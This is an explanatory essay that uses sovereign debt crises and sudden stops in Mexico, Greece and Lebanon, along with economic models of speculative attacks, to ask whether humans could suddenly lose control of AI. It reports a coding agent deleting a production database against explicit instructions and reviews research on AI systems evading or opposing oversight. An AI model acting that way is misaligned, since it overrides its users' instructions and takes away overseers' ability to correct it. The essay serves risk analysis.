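# Could humans lose control of AI suddenly after a long period of stability? What debt crises suggest

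## What is a sudden stop, and what would it mean to lose control of AI?

A sudden stop is an abrupt halt or reversal of the foreign lending on which a country depends. The term comes from research on the financial crises of the 1990s, when countries that had borrowed easily for years found within weeks that few would lend to them. Loss of control of AI is a state in which humans can no longer prevent, contain or reverse what AI systems do. Economists have studied sudden stops in many countries over three decades, but nobody has seen a large-scale loss of control of AI, so people who worry about it reason from theory, experiments and other fields. Some of them describe a scenario resembling a debt crisis, in which reliance on AI or hidden misbehaviour grows while everything seems to work, and control then fails quickly. The interviewer in IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute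 for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrows the line "Gradually, and then suddenly" from Hemingway's description of going bankrupt.

### How a country borrows

A government that spends more than it collects in taxes borrows the difference, mostly by selling bonds. A bond is a promise to pay interest for a fixed period and to repay the sum borrowed at the end, when the bond matures. Governments seldom have the whole sum available then, so they sell new bonds to pay off the old ones, which economists call rolling over the debt. This is legitimate and can go on for decades, but only while lenders are willing to buy the new bonds. When they are not, the government has to find the money elsewhere or default, which means failing to pay what it owes on time.

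How soon a debt falls due can therefore matter more than how large it is. In the Frontline television interview *Dr. Rudi Dornbusch*, the MIT economist Rudiger Dornbusch made this point about Mexico, whose currency collapsed in December 1994. He said that Mexico's total debt was moderate by international standards, but much of it came due within weeks. He compared this to a mortgage that must be repaid in thirty days, which people do not take out. In a conference paper, he described banks and firms in emerging markets that had made the same mistake by paying for property developments and even highways with short-term loans.

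Much of this borrowing is in dollars or another foreign currency, which the borrowing country cannot print. When lending stops, the country can draw on its reserves, the foreign currency that its central bank holds. Many governments also use their reserves to maintain a currency peg, a promise to exchange the national currency at a fixed rate. People who doubt the promise rush to buy dollars at that rate, and the central bank has to supply them from its reserves. If reserves run too low, the government abandons the peg, the currency loses value, and every dollar of foreign debt costs more to repay in local money. Because the same reserves back both the foreign debt and the peg, a loss of confidence in either leaves less money to support the other.

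### Where the term came from

*Currency Crises and Collapses* (Dornbusch, Goldfajn and Valdes, 1995), a study of Mexico and several similar cases, opens with a bankers' adage, "It is not speed that kills, it is the sudden stop." Three years later, the economist Guillermo Calvo took the phrase "sudden stop" from the paper and made it a technical term. Dornbusch later summed up the pattern as too much credit before a crisis and far too little once it hits, and said that another economist, Frank Taussig, had described it in 1927.

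Calvo (1998), in *Capital Flows and Capital-Market Crises*, started from an accounting identity that holds for any country with its own money:

KI = CAD + RA

KI stands for capital inflows, the net lending and investment from abroad. CAD is the current account deficit, roughly the amount by which the country's payments to foreigners for goods, services and income exceed what it earns from them. RA is the yearly addition to reserves. Suppose a country runs a deficit of $10 billion a year and foreigners supply $12 billion, so its reserves grow by $2 billion a year and have reached $20 billion. Then foreigners stop supplying new money, though they withdraw none. With KI at zero, the country must either close its $10 billion deficit at once or pay for it from reserves, which will last two years. If $30 billion of old debt also matures over the coming year and lenders refuse to roll it over, KI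 falls to minus $30 billion, and reserves drain at a rate of $40 billion a year and run out in six months.

That is why Calvo thought short maturities made the ground "more fertile" for a crisis, although a stop can happen without them. The schedule of maturing debt limits how far KI can fall in a short period. He also defined a sudden stop as "largely unexpected", and much of its damage comes from the surprise. Builders and shopkeepers borrow on the assumption that prices and demand will stay roughly the same, so when spending suddenly contracts, many cannot repay. The same contraction spread over ten years would be an ordinary adjustment.

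### Losing control of AI

Carried over to AI, a sudden stop would be an abrupt end to humans' ability to direct and correct AI systems. Loss of control is the state on the far side of it, and there are better and worse versions of that state. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works on the subject, found 40 scenarios of lost control in them, and judged only 12 concrete enough to put a cost on. They sort such scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way). To interrupt the harm, in their image, is to halt a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. They distinguish three degrees:

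- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its economic damage stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at enormous cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as an event can be, and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

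Stix and colleagues used one estimate of economic damage to rate both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, so a severe scenario in their chart is automatically a persistent one. A comparison with debt has to separate the two, because sudden stops are severe but countries recover from them. About two years after Mexico's collapse, Dornbusch told Frontline that the country had come through better than virtually anyone had expected. A debt crisis can therefore serve as a model for bounded loss of control, but it has no counterpart to the permanence of strict loss of control.

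Official definitions differ on whether control must be beyond recovery before it counts as lost. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to last. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one route to catastrophe, which it measures in deaths, injuries and property damage. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly includes loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" among critical safety incidents. Neither passage mentions recovery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, counts control as lost only when there is "no clear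 path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does so only when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

Whether control could be lost suddenly depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Under the EU wording, this was arguably a sudden loss of control that has already happened, while under the stricter wordings it was a malfunction. The harder question concerns the bounded and strict degrees, which also differ greatly in practice. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds a framework for emergencies on this difference. Governments need containment plans if recovery is extremely costly, but if recovery is impossible, a response plan is useless and only work done beforehand can help.

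*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control comes in degrees, one group can lose it while another keeps it, and people can lose it without any AI system gaining it. Similarly, in a sudden stop, lenders decline to lend, each for their own reasons, and the government can no longer do what it planned, even though nobody has taken over its finances.

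Most research has looked at something more like AI seizing control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems evade or oppose oversight, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. Its chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also deal with the active kind in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 experimental studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. That evidence covers models available up to mid-2025, and today's models are far more advanced. Stix and colleagues excluded gradual disempowerment as too uncertain for their method. These assessments therefore give the least coverage to slowly growing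 dependence, the AI risk that most resembles accumulating debt.

### What "sudden" can mean

None of the official definitions covers speed, and the word "sudden" is ambiguous. It can mean that a collapse is fast once it begins, that it is unexpected, or that it is out of proportion to its trigger. People who agree that a crisis was sudden may therefore mean different things.

Mexico's collapse was fast. "It took forever and then it took a night," Dornbusch told Frontline. But not everyone found it unexpected. According to Dornbusch and colleagues, some observers thought the collapse inevitable and only its timing uncertain, while others blamed a blunder by a new government in a healthy economy. In 1993, Dornbusch himself had taken President Carlos Salinas diagrams showing Mexico on the course that had led Chile to a crash a decade earlier. Yet the violence of the collapse surprised virtually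 everyone.

Russia's crisis of 1998 is a better example of disproportion. Calvo and Talvi (2005), in *Sudden Stop, Financial Factors and Economic Collapse in Latin America*, found that it had a large effect on the flow of capital to emerging markets, especially those in Latin America, on the other side of the world. This meaning of "sudden" matters most for the comparison with AI. If a small or distant event does great damage, something already in place must have contributed, and we can look for it.

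A collapse can have any of these properties without the others. A quick break need not be a catastrophe. Dornbusch remembered the aftermath of the British and Italian devaluations of 1992 as "moments of sweet liberation". When a runaway lorry flattens a parked car, the wreck is fast and unexpected, but the force of the impact explains all the damage. If a lender gives a year's notice and then stops on the appointed day, the collapse is fast, but everyone expected it. Similarly, if an AI system escaped its operators' control within an hour, after years of public warnings that it might, the loss would be fast but not very surprising. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the researchers in the IST interview, most fears the reverse, a loss so gradual that people fail to notice it until it is too late.

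### The point of no return

The moment when it becomes "too late" may pass without any outward sign. Suppose a driver leaves the last filling station on a desert road with enough fuel for forty miles, and the next town is sixty miles away. After twenty miles, she has just enough fuel to get back. A mile later she doesn't, although the car will run normally for another nineteen miles. The engine stops when the fuel runs out, but she made the mistake that stranded her half an hour earlier, when she didn't turn back. She could have caught it by checking the fuel gauge and a map, but not by listening to the engine.

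Currency crises have a similar gap. According to an IMF lecture, the full crash of a country's currency typically comes six to 13 months after its reserves peak, which is when inflows cease. Governments often spend those months insisting that they will not devalue, running down their reserves, and replacing long-term debt with short-term debt and local-currency debt with foreign-currency debt. The situation starts to worsen when reserves peak, but that need not be the point of no return. A government that devalues early, while its reserves are still large, may suffer little damage, and Dornbusch believed that Mexico could have done this in 1993. At some point between the peak and the crash, it becomes too late to avoid serious damage, but even with hindsight it is hard to identify the day.

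For AI, the point of no return is the moment after which humans cannot recover control. It might come when the last people able to run some vital system by hand retire, even if the AI that replaced them is working perfectly that day. Strictly speaking, only a permanent loss of control has such a point. In a bounded loss, the comparable moment is when humans miss their last chance to recover with tolerable harm. IST's five warning levels for policymakers reflect the same distinction. At the third level, people can still intervene and change course, and at the fourth, that ability may start to break down.

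### Build-up, calm, trigger, collapse

The pattern has four parts. The first is a build-up, the slow growth of whatever makes a later collapse possible, such as short-term foreign debt. The second is calm, because prices and payments look stable during those same years. Then a trigger, perhaps a minor one, sets off a collapse that undoes years of arrangements in days or weeks. In the AI version, the build-up would be unchecked reliance on AI systems or undetected misbehaviour, and it might end in what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability". The calm would be a long run of good service. A malfunction could be the trigger, and the collapse would be people abruptly losing the ability to direct and correct the systems.

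Whether AI could follow this course depends on whether the conditions that produce the pattern in finance have an equivalent in AI. Answering that question would not tell us whether anyone could see a loss of control coming. Calvo acknowledged a similar limit in his own work. He could explain how a sudden stop wrecks an economy and name some early warning signs, but he offered no way to estimate the probability of one, because in his models the same country could end up in a crisis or avoid it, and the theory did not determine which. Investors in Mexico faced this problem in practice. As Dornbusch told Frontline, "to say it will happen is not enough," and they were earning good returns while they waited.

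## Have debt crises really followed long periods of calm?

Dornbusch thought Mexico's collapse followed a general rule. He told Frontline that a crisis takes much longer to arrive than people think, "and then it happens much faster than you would have thought." He was comparing events with people's expectations and didn't specify a length of time, so a crisis that took two years to arrive could fit his rule if people had expected it within months. The claim that crises follow decades of calm is much stronger. Mexico, Greece and Lebanon are good cases to test it on, because each had a reputation for stability and lost it in its crisis.

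### Mexico

Mexico had been stable for only about six years when the peso collapsed in late 1994. It had been through several financial crises since 1976, and in 1982 it could not keep up payments on $80 billion of debt, according to *Mexico's Financial Crisis* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The stable period began in 1988, when the government fixed the peso against the dollar. The government later let the peso weaken slightly each day, and from 1991 it kept the rate within a band. Inflation fell, and foreign money poured in. In late September 1994, less than three months before the collapse, Mexico's finance minister told his foreign counterparts that the country had been a "pioneer" of economic reform, according to the IMF's official history.

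Most of the debt that did the damage in Mexico was new. On 23 March 1994, an assassin killed Luis Donaldo Colosio, the ruling party's presidential candidate. The killing frightened investors, and Mexico's reserves fell from $24.4 billion to $17.3 billion in April alone. To keep its lenders, the government sold them tesobonos, short-term bonds repaid in pesos but linked to the dollar, so the government would bear the loss if the peso fell. It owed $3.1 billion in tesobonos at the end of March and $29.2 billion in December, when its reserves were down to about $10 billion.

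On 20 December, the government let the peso fall by about 15%. It lost more than $4 billion of reserves the next day, and the day after that it stopped defending the currency. The collapse was as fast as Dornbusch said, but the months before it were not calm. Those months included Colosio's murder, fighting in the state of Chiapas, a second political assassination and a rise in US interest rates, which drew money back to the United States.

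Economists disagree about how much of Mexico's crisis had been building for years. *The Collapse of the Mexican Peso* argues that the condition of the economy cannot fully explain the crisis, and blames the shocks of 1994 and the government's response. If so, Mexico is a poor example of a slow build-up. Dornbusch put more weight on the exchange rate. Prices had risen faster in Mexico than in the United States while the peso barely moved, so imports became cheap and the country bought far more abroad than it sold. Even on his account, the build-up took about six years.

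### Greece

Greece adopted the euro in 2001, and investors were soon lending to it on almost the same terms as to Germany. Between 2001 and 2007, the gap between the two governments' borrowing costs, called the spread, averaged 27 basis points (0.27 percentage points), according to the European Business Review. On a loan of €1,000, Greece paid €2.70 a year more than Germany did. Monokroussos (2010) found in *What explains the recent widening in sovereign bond yield spreads?* that the two countries' ten-year borrowing costs moved almost together until mid-July 2007, with a correlation of about 0.97. Over the same years, Greece's budget and current account deficits both grew, as Gibson, Hall and Tavlas (2010) describe in *The Greek financial crisis*.

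Greece's calm was more impressive than Mexico's. The Mexican government was managing the price of the peso, so a steady peso mostly showed that the government could still afford to do so. Thousands of investors who stood to lose money set the Greek spread, with nobody holding it down, and they charged Greece little more than Germany.

The calm ended in stages. Spreads widened during the global financial crisis, and Greece's passed 160 basis points in November 2008. In October 2009, a new government announced that the budget deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. Borrowing costs climbed until 23 April 2010, when Greece asked its euro partners and the IMF for emergency loans because it could no longer afford to borrow on the markets. The request came six months after the open crisis began and more than two years after the first signs of trouble.

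Greece still lost access to the markets faster than some pessimists had feared. In November 2009, Hardouvelis (2009), then chief economist of the Greek bank Eurobank, warned that the government's debt was approaching 115% of GDP, the country's yearly output, and could rise explosively over the next three or four years. Greece lost market access about five months later.

### Lebanon

Of the three, only Lebanon had a calm that lasted decades. *Lebanon at Risk* (Diwan and Chaoul, 2023) dates the Lebanese pound's peg to the dollar to 1997, while the World Bank's *Lebanon Economic Monitor* (2022) dates it to late 1998. The rate then stayed at about 1,507.5 pounds to the dollar until 2019. The pound had been far less stable in the 1980s, when the price of a dollar rose from about 3.5 pounds to more than 500. In 2017, the IMF wrote that Lebanon had maintained financial stability for a quarter of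 a century.

Apart from the exchange rate, little in Lebanon was calm. A bomb killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in 2005, Lebanon and Israel were at war in 2006, and Syria's civil war began next door in 2011. The financial system nearly collapsed in 2001–02 and again after the 2006 war, and foreign governments rescued it both times. Diwan and Chaoul suspect that these rescues made people feel less urgency when the danger returned after 2016.

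The government's debt did not grow steadily either. It fell from about 200% of GDP in 2005 to 130% in 2012 before climbing again. The more dangerous build-up was at the central bank. Lebanese people at home and abroad put dollars into Lebanese banks, which paid high interest. The banks passed many of those dollars on to the central bank, which paid even higher interest. The central bank in turn financed the government, so people's savings came to depend on the government's ability to pay (Baz, Cathcart and Michaelides, 2025, *Lebanon*). The share of the banks' assets held at the central bank rose from 35% in 2006 to 70% by 2019.

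In 2016, the net reserves of Lebanon's central bank turned negative, meaning it owed more foreign currency than it held. From then on, it was defending the peg with depositors' money. But its gross reserves, which don't subtract what it owed, looked healthier. By the World Bank's figures, they would have paid for about 12 months of imports in 2013 and more than 15 months in 2017. The World Bank later said Lebanon's borrowing had created an "illusion of stability" (The National, 2022).

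Capital inflows to Lebanon had already fallen from $17.2 billion in 2016 to $12 billion in 2017 and $3.2 billion in 2018. Depositors, mostly very large ones, withdrew more than $10 billion during 2019. On 17 October, the IMF's *Lebanon* (2019), its regular review of the economy, stated that financial stability "has been maintained", although deposit inflows had slowed. The next day, there were huge protests and the banks closed. When they reopened two weeks later, they rationed withdrawals.

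Lebanon's government defaulted in March 2020. By early 2023, the Lebanese pound had lost 98% of its value. The economy shrank by 36% between 2018 and 2022 after adjusting for inflation, and by 62% in dollars at the market exchange rate. No single event explains losses this large. Diwan and Chaoul say that the run began when depositors lost confidence in the banks, and that the government's default resulted from the financial crisis rather than causing it.

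### What lenders and rating agencies noticed

Lenders who see danger coming should demand more interest, so a widening gap between the rates on a government's bonds and on safer ones should warn of a crisis. Mexico offers an unusually clean test because its government was selling two kinds of short-term bond. Cetes were ordinary peso bonds, whose holders would lose money if the peso fell. Tesobonos protected their holders against that, leaving default as the main worry. *The Mexican Peso Crisis*, an article by Truman, a senior Federal Reserve economist, reports that at the end of November 1994, three-month cetes paid 9.88 percentage points more interest than US government bills, while three-month tesobonos paid 1.77 points more.

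These figures imply that, three weeks before the collapse, investors saw some danger of a devaluation but almost none of a default. The gap between the two bonds was about 8 percentage points a year, or 2% over three months. If a devaluation would cost investors 15%, a 2% premium fairly compensates them for about a one-in-seven chance of it. The extra interest on tesobonos was 0.44% over three months. If a default would cost investors half their money, that fairly compensates them for a chance of less than one in a hundred. These odds are rough, and would be lower still if we allowed for investors' dislike of risk and the small daily slippage that the government already permitted.

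In one sense they were right. The tesobono holders got all their money back, because the United States, the IMF and others put together a rescue package of up to $48.8 billion. Truman suggests that investors may have been counting on a rescue, since the US had led several earlier ones for Mexico. A spread measures what lenders expect to lose, and lenders can lose nothing in a crisis that ruins many of the country's people.

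Greek spreads were a poor guide for a different reason. Before the global crisis, according to Eurobank (2017), the price of government debt in the euro area had little to do with the state of each country's finances. When Greek spreads widened in 2008, those of Italy, Spain and Portugal also hit records, so the increases did not show which country would fail first. Gibson and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2010 Greece's spreads were sometimes lower and sometimes higher than its economic condition justified. In Monokroussos's model, Greek and Portuguese bonds were the cheapest in the euro area in March 2010, meaning they seemed to pay more than the risk warranted. Two years later, Greece cancelled more than half the face value of the bonds that private investors held.

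Rating agencies, which grade governments on how likely they are to repay, had the opposite problem in Lebanon. They rated its debt as speculative from 1997 onwards and mostly lowered their grades after that. This was a fair judgement of the risk, but an investor who acted on it at once would have missed two decades of high interest. The agencies also disagreed when the end was near. On 23 August 2019, eight weeks before the banks shut, Fitch Ratings cut its grade to CCC (*Fitch Downgrades Lebanon to 'CCC'*, 2019). On the same day, S&P Global Ratings (2019) left its grade at B- but warned that it might lower it within six to 12 months. S&P cut its grade to CCC in November (MEED, *S&P lowers Lebanon's sovereign rating*, 2019), when depositors could no longer get at their savings.

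A better warning had come two years earlier, in mid-2017, when foreign investors began to avoid Lebanon's new dollar bonds. Only investors inside the country bought later issues, so the government could still borrow, but from a shrinking group of lenders.

Three cases are too few to show whether ratings change before or after crises. Reinhart (2002), in *Default, Currency Crises and Sovereign Credit Ratings*, tested whether a change in a country's rating over one year helped to predict a currency crisis the next year. She used roughly two decades of ratings for 46 to 62 countries, depending on the agency. Changes in Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings did not help to predict crises. Ratings from the magazine *Institutional Investor* did slightly better, but the effect was tiny and disappeared when she changed the time window. Their false alarms were about as frequent as their good signals.

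Ratings predicted defaults better than they predicted currency crises, but this result became shakier when Reinhart also counted as defaulters countries such as Mexico, which would almost certainly have defaulted without a rescue. She notes that spreads are poor predictors of currency crises too. The agencies were much quicker to react to crises than to anticipate them, and *Institutional Investor* downgraded 79% of emerging economies within a year after they had a currency crisis. Reinhart thinks the agencies were watching the wrong things, such as the ratio of debt to exports, and neglecting how soon debts fell due, which has proved more useful in statistical forecasting models.

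### High debt without a crisis

Shortly before Lebanon's collapse, the Middle East Institute ranked its debt as the third highest in the world relative to GDP, behind Japan's and Greece's. Lebanon and Greece both had a debt catastrophe, but Japan's government has owed more than twice the country's annual output for over a decade without defaulting.

Japan owes its debt in yen, which its central bank can create, and mostly to lenders at home. The Lebanese case suggests that the currency matters more than the lenders' nationality. Lebanon also owed much of its debt at home, but its banks had promised their depositors dollars, which no Lebanese institution could print. Owing the money at home deepened the crisis, because the losses had to fall on somebody in Lebanon and the politicians could not agree on whom. According to Diwan and Chaoul, many people had at first thought it would make the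 problem easy to solve.

Japan shows that very high debt can last for many years without a collapse, so the amount of debt alone cannot determine when a crisis comes. Japan may still have a crisis, and in 2015 people could have called Lebanon a counter-example almost as reasonably. But if every quiet year counts as part of the build-up to a crash, no amount of calm could count as evidence against the theory.

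Other countries have paid down their debts gradually. Belgium's public debt fell from more than 130% of GDP in 1993 to less than 90% in 2007. Few people outside Belgium remember this, because there was no dramatic rescue.

At the other extreme, some countries never had a calm period. Reinhart, Rogoff and Savastano studied more than 100 countries, with records going back to the 1820s, and describe a pattern of "serial default", in which the same governments repeatedly fail to pay. They argue that a history of default and inflation makes a country less able to carry debt, and that for some countries the safe level of foreign debt may be as low as 15% of national income. In countries with this history, an earlier default is the obvious warning sign of another.

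### The trouble with studying only collapses

This account includes Mexico, Greece and Lebanon because they collapsed. Anyone who looks back from a collapse will usually find some quiet years before it, and knowing what followed makes those years look ominous. Similar years in Belgium look like good management because no collapse followed.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 90 out of 100 countries have had ten quiet years and the other ten have been in constant trouble. Over the next two years, one in ten of the quiet countries has a crisis, as do three in ten of the troubled ones, which makes nine crises in quiet countries and three in troubled ones. A historian who studied only those 12 crises would correctly report that three-quarters of them followed a decade of calm, even though the quiet countries were only a third as likely as the troubled ones to have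 a crisis.

To find out whether calm is a bad sign, we need to count the calm periods that ended well along with those that ended badly. Reinhart's study of ratings makes this kind of comparison for downgrades, because she includes the months in which no crisis followed. The three case histories don't let us make it for calm periods. They show that great danger can exist during a quiet decade, but they are no evidence that the quiet itself is dangerous.

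### How long the calm usually lasts

Reinhart also counted 106 defaults and 154 currency crises in 59 mostly developing countries between 1970 and 1999. On average, each country had a currency crisis every 11 or 12 years and a default about every 17. If currency crises had struck these countries evenly and at random, about one in six would have gone 20 years without one. The real share was probably higher, because some countries had far more crises than others. Still, a calm as long as Lebanon's was unusual for a country of this kind.

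The length of each calm also depends on when we start and stop the clock:

| Country | Generous count | Stricter count | Speed of the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Nearly 7 years, from the fixing of the peso in 1988 to December 1994 | 6 years, ending when reserves fell in spring 1994 | 2 days from devaluation to the end of the band |
| Greece | Nearly 9 years, from adopting the euro to October 2009 | 6½ years, ending in mid-2007 | 6 months from the new deficit figures to the request for loans |
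| Lebanon | 21 or 22 years, the life of the peg | 12 years, from the rescue of 2007 | 1 day for the banks to shut, 5 months to default |

These cases support the idea of a sudden collapse better than the idea of a long calm before it. Two of the three collapses had a decisive phase that lasted days, and Greece's took months. Only Lebanon had decades of stability first, and it needed two foreign rescues and very loyal depositors to sustain it. In Greece and Mexico, the stable period was closer to six to nine years, and Mexico built up most of its tesobono debt in nine months. If AI follows the same pattern, the build-up to a loss of control need not take decades, so people are not safe just because they began relying on AI recently.

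## Why would a slow build-up end in a sudden run?

Money had been leaving both Mexico and Lebanon for months when the remaining investors and depositors rushed to get out within days. A slow drain need not end in a rush. A tank with a small leak empties steadily, and its owner can work out how long the water will last. Economists have built several models of why a country's reserves and credit can instead run out suddenly, each under its own conditions.

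### Why speculators don't wait for the reserves to run out

The oldest of these models grew out of work on gold prices. In 1978, Stephen Salant and Dale Henderson of the US Federal Reserve worked out what would happen if a government fixed the price of gold by selling from a limited stockpile. According to *Flood on Speculative Attacks*, Paul Krugman visited the Federal Reserve soon afterwards and saw that the same reasoning applied to currency pegs. *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman, 1979) describes a standard crisis in which reserves decline gradually until speculators suddenly buy all that remain, generally well before the gradual decline would have exhausted them. Robert Flood and Peter Garber simplified the model in 1984, in what Krugman's *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (1999) calls a "much cleaner paper".

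The government in this model runs a deficit, and its central bank creates money to cover it. The central bank has also promised to sell dollars at a fixed price. People want to hold only so much of the national currency, so they take the extra money to the central bank and swap it for dollars. Reserves therefore fall each year by the amount of new money. If they start at R0 and fall by m a year, they should last R0/m years. But Flood and Kramer (1996), in *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994*, show that the attack comes sooner, at time

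T = R0/m − k

Here k is the percentage by which the demand for money falls when interest rates rise by one percentage point. Suppose reserves start at 100 and fall by 5 a year. Without an attack they would last 20 years, but if k is 3, the attack comes after 17 years and uses up the remaining 15 at once.

To see where the 15 comes from, suppose people hold 150 of the national currency, in the same units as the reserves. While the peg lasts, the currency keeps its value, and interest rates match those abroad. Once the peg ends, adding 5 of new money a year makes the currency lose value, at first by about 3.3% a year (5 divided by 150). Lenders want compensation for that loss, so interest rates rise by 3.3 percentage points, and people want to hold 10% less money, which is 15. They use that 15 to buy the last of the central bank's reserves.

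Speculators would lose money by attacking much earlier. If they bought all the reserves in year 10, the government would have printed so little money that the currency would be worth more without the peg than with it. The price of a dollar would fall by 23%, and so would the value of the dollars they had just bought. But they wouldn't wait until year 20 either, because the price of a dollar would then jump by 10% when the reserves ran out. Anyone who bought dollars the day before would make 10% overnight, so speculators would keep trying to buy before each other. This brings the attack forward to year 17, when running out of reserves would no longer make the price jump.

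The suddenness depends entirely on k. If people held the same amount of money whatever the interest rate, k would be zero and the reserves would run down smoothly until year 20. A larger deficit makes the attack earlier and bigger. If reserves fell by 10 a year instead of 5, they would last ten years without an attack, but the attack would come at year 7 and take the remaining 30. Feenstra and Taylor's textbook also concludes that faster money creation leads to an earlier collapse and a bigger final loss.

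The collapse in this model is fast, but everyone can calculate its date, so nobody panics or is surprised. Flood and Garber also worked out a version in which credit growth varies unpredictably, so nobody knows the date. Interest rates then rise as reserves fall, because a collapse is becoming more likely, and the currency drops abruptly when the peg breaks. This version is closer to Mexico in 1994, when investors demanded much more interest on ordinary peso bonds than on those linked to the dollar.

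### Governments that could have held on

The central bank in Krugman's model keeps selling dollars until it has none left, whatever speculators do, but real central banks try to stop speculators. When speculators attacked the Greek drachma in May 1994, the Bank of Greece spent about $1 billion in a week, a quarter of its liquid reserves. It also raised its overnight penalty rate to 185%. To bet against a currency, speculators borrow it and sell it, and at such interest rates they lose money unless the currency falls sharply and very soon. The attack failed, and by mid-June the drachma had more than regained what it had lost against the dollar.

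Sweden fought off a similar attack in September 1992 but gave up in November. Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, points out that Sweden's reserves had not been trending downward before that summer. In September, the central bank defended the krona by raising its overnight lending rate to 500%. When speculators returned in November, the bank sold more than 160 billion kronor's worth of foreign currency in six days but raised interest rates only a little. It let the krona float on 19 November. Few investors had been demanding compensation for this risk. A German who had kept money in kronor since June 1991 ended up slightly worse off, while one who had kept it in marks earned almost 10% a year.

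Sweden could have borrowed more reserves or raised interest rates again. But unemployment was climbing, the banks were in trouble, and Britain and Italy had already abandoned their pegs, so Sweden had less to prove by keeping its own. Obstfeld concludes that the loss of reserves was a symptom of the collapse and not its cause. The government gave up the peg because defending it was doing too much harm to the economy.

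Speculators can increase that pain. If they expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest rates, which make the peg more expensive to defend and a devaluation more likely. In *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, Obstfeld had already shown that even a peg that could have lasted forever may break this way. Unlike the crisis in Krugman's model, a self-fulfilling crisis has no set date. According to Obstfeld, it needs no long build-up, and seemingly minor events can set it off.

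### The crisis zone

Harold Cole and Timothy Kehoe applied the idea of a self-fulfilling crisis to government debt. They modelled Mexico's collapse in *A Self-Fulfilling Model of Mexico's 1994-95 Debt Crisis* (1996) and developed the theory further in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (1998; journal version 2000). In their model, the government offers new bonds, lenders decide whether to buy them, and only then does the government decide whether to repay its old debt. Each lender who buys a new bond is therefore relying on other lenders to buy the rest.

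Suppose a government collects 100 a year in tax and would rather default than cut its spending below 70. All of its debt is in one-year bonds. If it owes 30 or less, it can repay without any new loans, so no lender needs to worry about whether the others will lend. Suppose also that a debt of more than 200 would be such a burden that the government would default even if lenders were willing to roll it over. The crisis zone lies between these two thresholds. At a debt of 120, a lender who expects others to lend also expects repayment, so she lends. If she expects the others to refuse, she refuses too. Either expectation turns out to be correct if all the lenders share it.

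The theory doesn't determine which of the two outcomes a country gets. Cole and Kehoe leave it to what economists call a sunspot, a random event that has no bearing on the government's ability to pay but makes lenders expect each other to refuse to lend. If the chance of such a panic is 3% a year, a country in the zone has a 97% chance of getting through one year and about a 54% chance (0.97^20) of getting through 20. After those 20 quiet years, the chance of a panic in the next year is still 3%.

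Calm is only weak evidence that the country is outside the zone. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that the country is in the zone or completely safe should still see a 35% chance that it is in the zone after 20 quiet years.

She ought to learn more from interest rates. *Gambling for Redemption and Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (Conesa and Kehoe, 2015) extends the model and shows how lenders price the bonds. If lenders see a 3% chance of a panic in which they would lose everything, they want about 3 percentage points of extra interest. Greece's average spread of 0.27 points between 2001 and 2007 would fit a chance of about one in 370 a year. So the model can easily explain decades of uninterrupted payments, but it can explain low spreads only if a panic is very unlikely. If the danger was much greater, lenders must have failed to see it, and explaining that failure requires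 a different kind of model.

Longer maturities shrink the crisis zone because less debt falls due at once. If the government with a debt of 120 had borrowed for five years instead of one, with a fifth of its bonds maturing each year, only 24 would fall due this year, and it could pay that from taxes even if nobody lent to it. The lower threshold would rise from 30 to 150. With ten-year bonds it would rise to 300, above the upper threshold, so there would be no crisis zone. This arithmetic ignores interest and assumes that a panic lasts no more than a year, but longer maturities also shrink the zone in the full models. Conesa and Kehoe find that with bonds that never mature, this kind of crisis is impossible. Kehoe and Cole calculated that Mexico's debt, by contrast, was so short-term that even the moderate amount it owed was in the zone.

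A country can also enter the zone without borrowing more. If a recession cut our government's tax revenue from 100 to 90, it could repay only 20 without new loans, so a debt of 25 that used to be safe would now be exposed to a panic. The safest response is to pay down debt until the country leaves the zone, though Cole and Kehoe show that this may be very gradual if the debt is large or a panic is unlikely. Conesa and Kehoe find that a government in recession may rationally borrow more to avoid painful cuts, hoping that the economy will recover before lenders panic. They call this gambling for redemption. Longer bond maturities protect a government from panic but make this gamble more tempting.

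### What decides the day

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin wanted to explain the date of a panic rather than leave it to chance. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998), they noted that, by most accounts, speculators could have broken the Mexican peso perhaps a year earlier than they did, and some European pegs at least two years earlier. Their explanation for the timing was the small differences between what each speculator knows.

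In their model, each speculator can pay a fee to bet against a currency. If the economy is weak enough, the government will abandon the peg whatever speculators do. If it is strong enough, the currency would fall too little for a bet to cover its fee, so nobody bets. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack", and a bet pays off only if enough other speculators also bet. When everyone knows exactly how strong the economy is, and knows that everyone else knows, a currency in this middle range could either survive or collapse, as in Cole and Kehoe's model.

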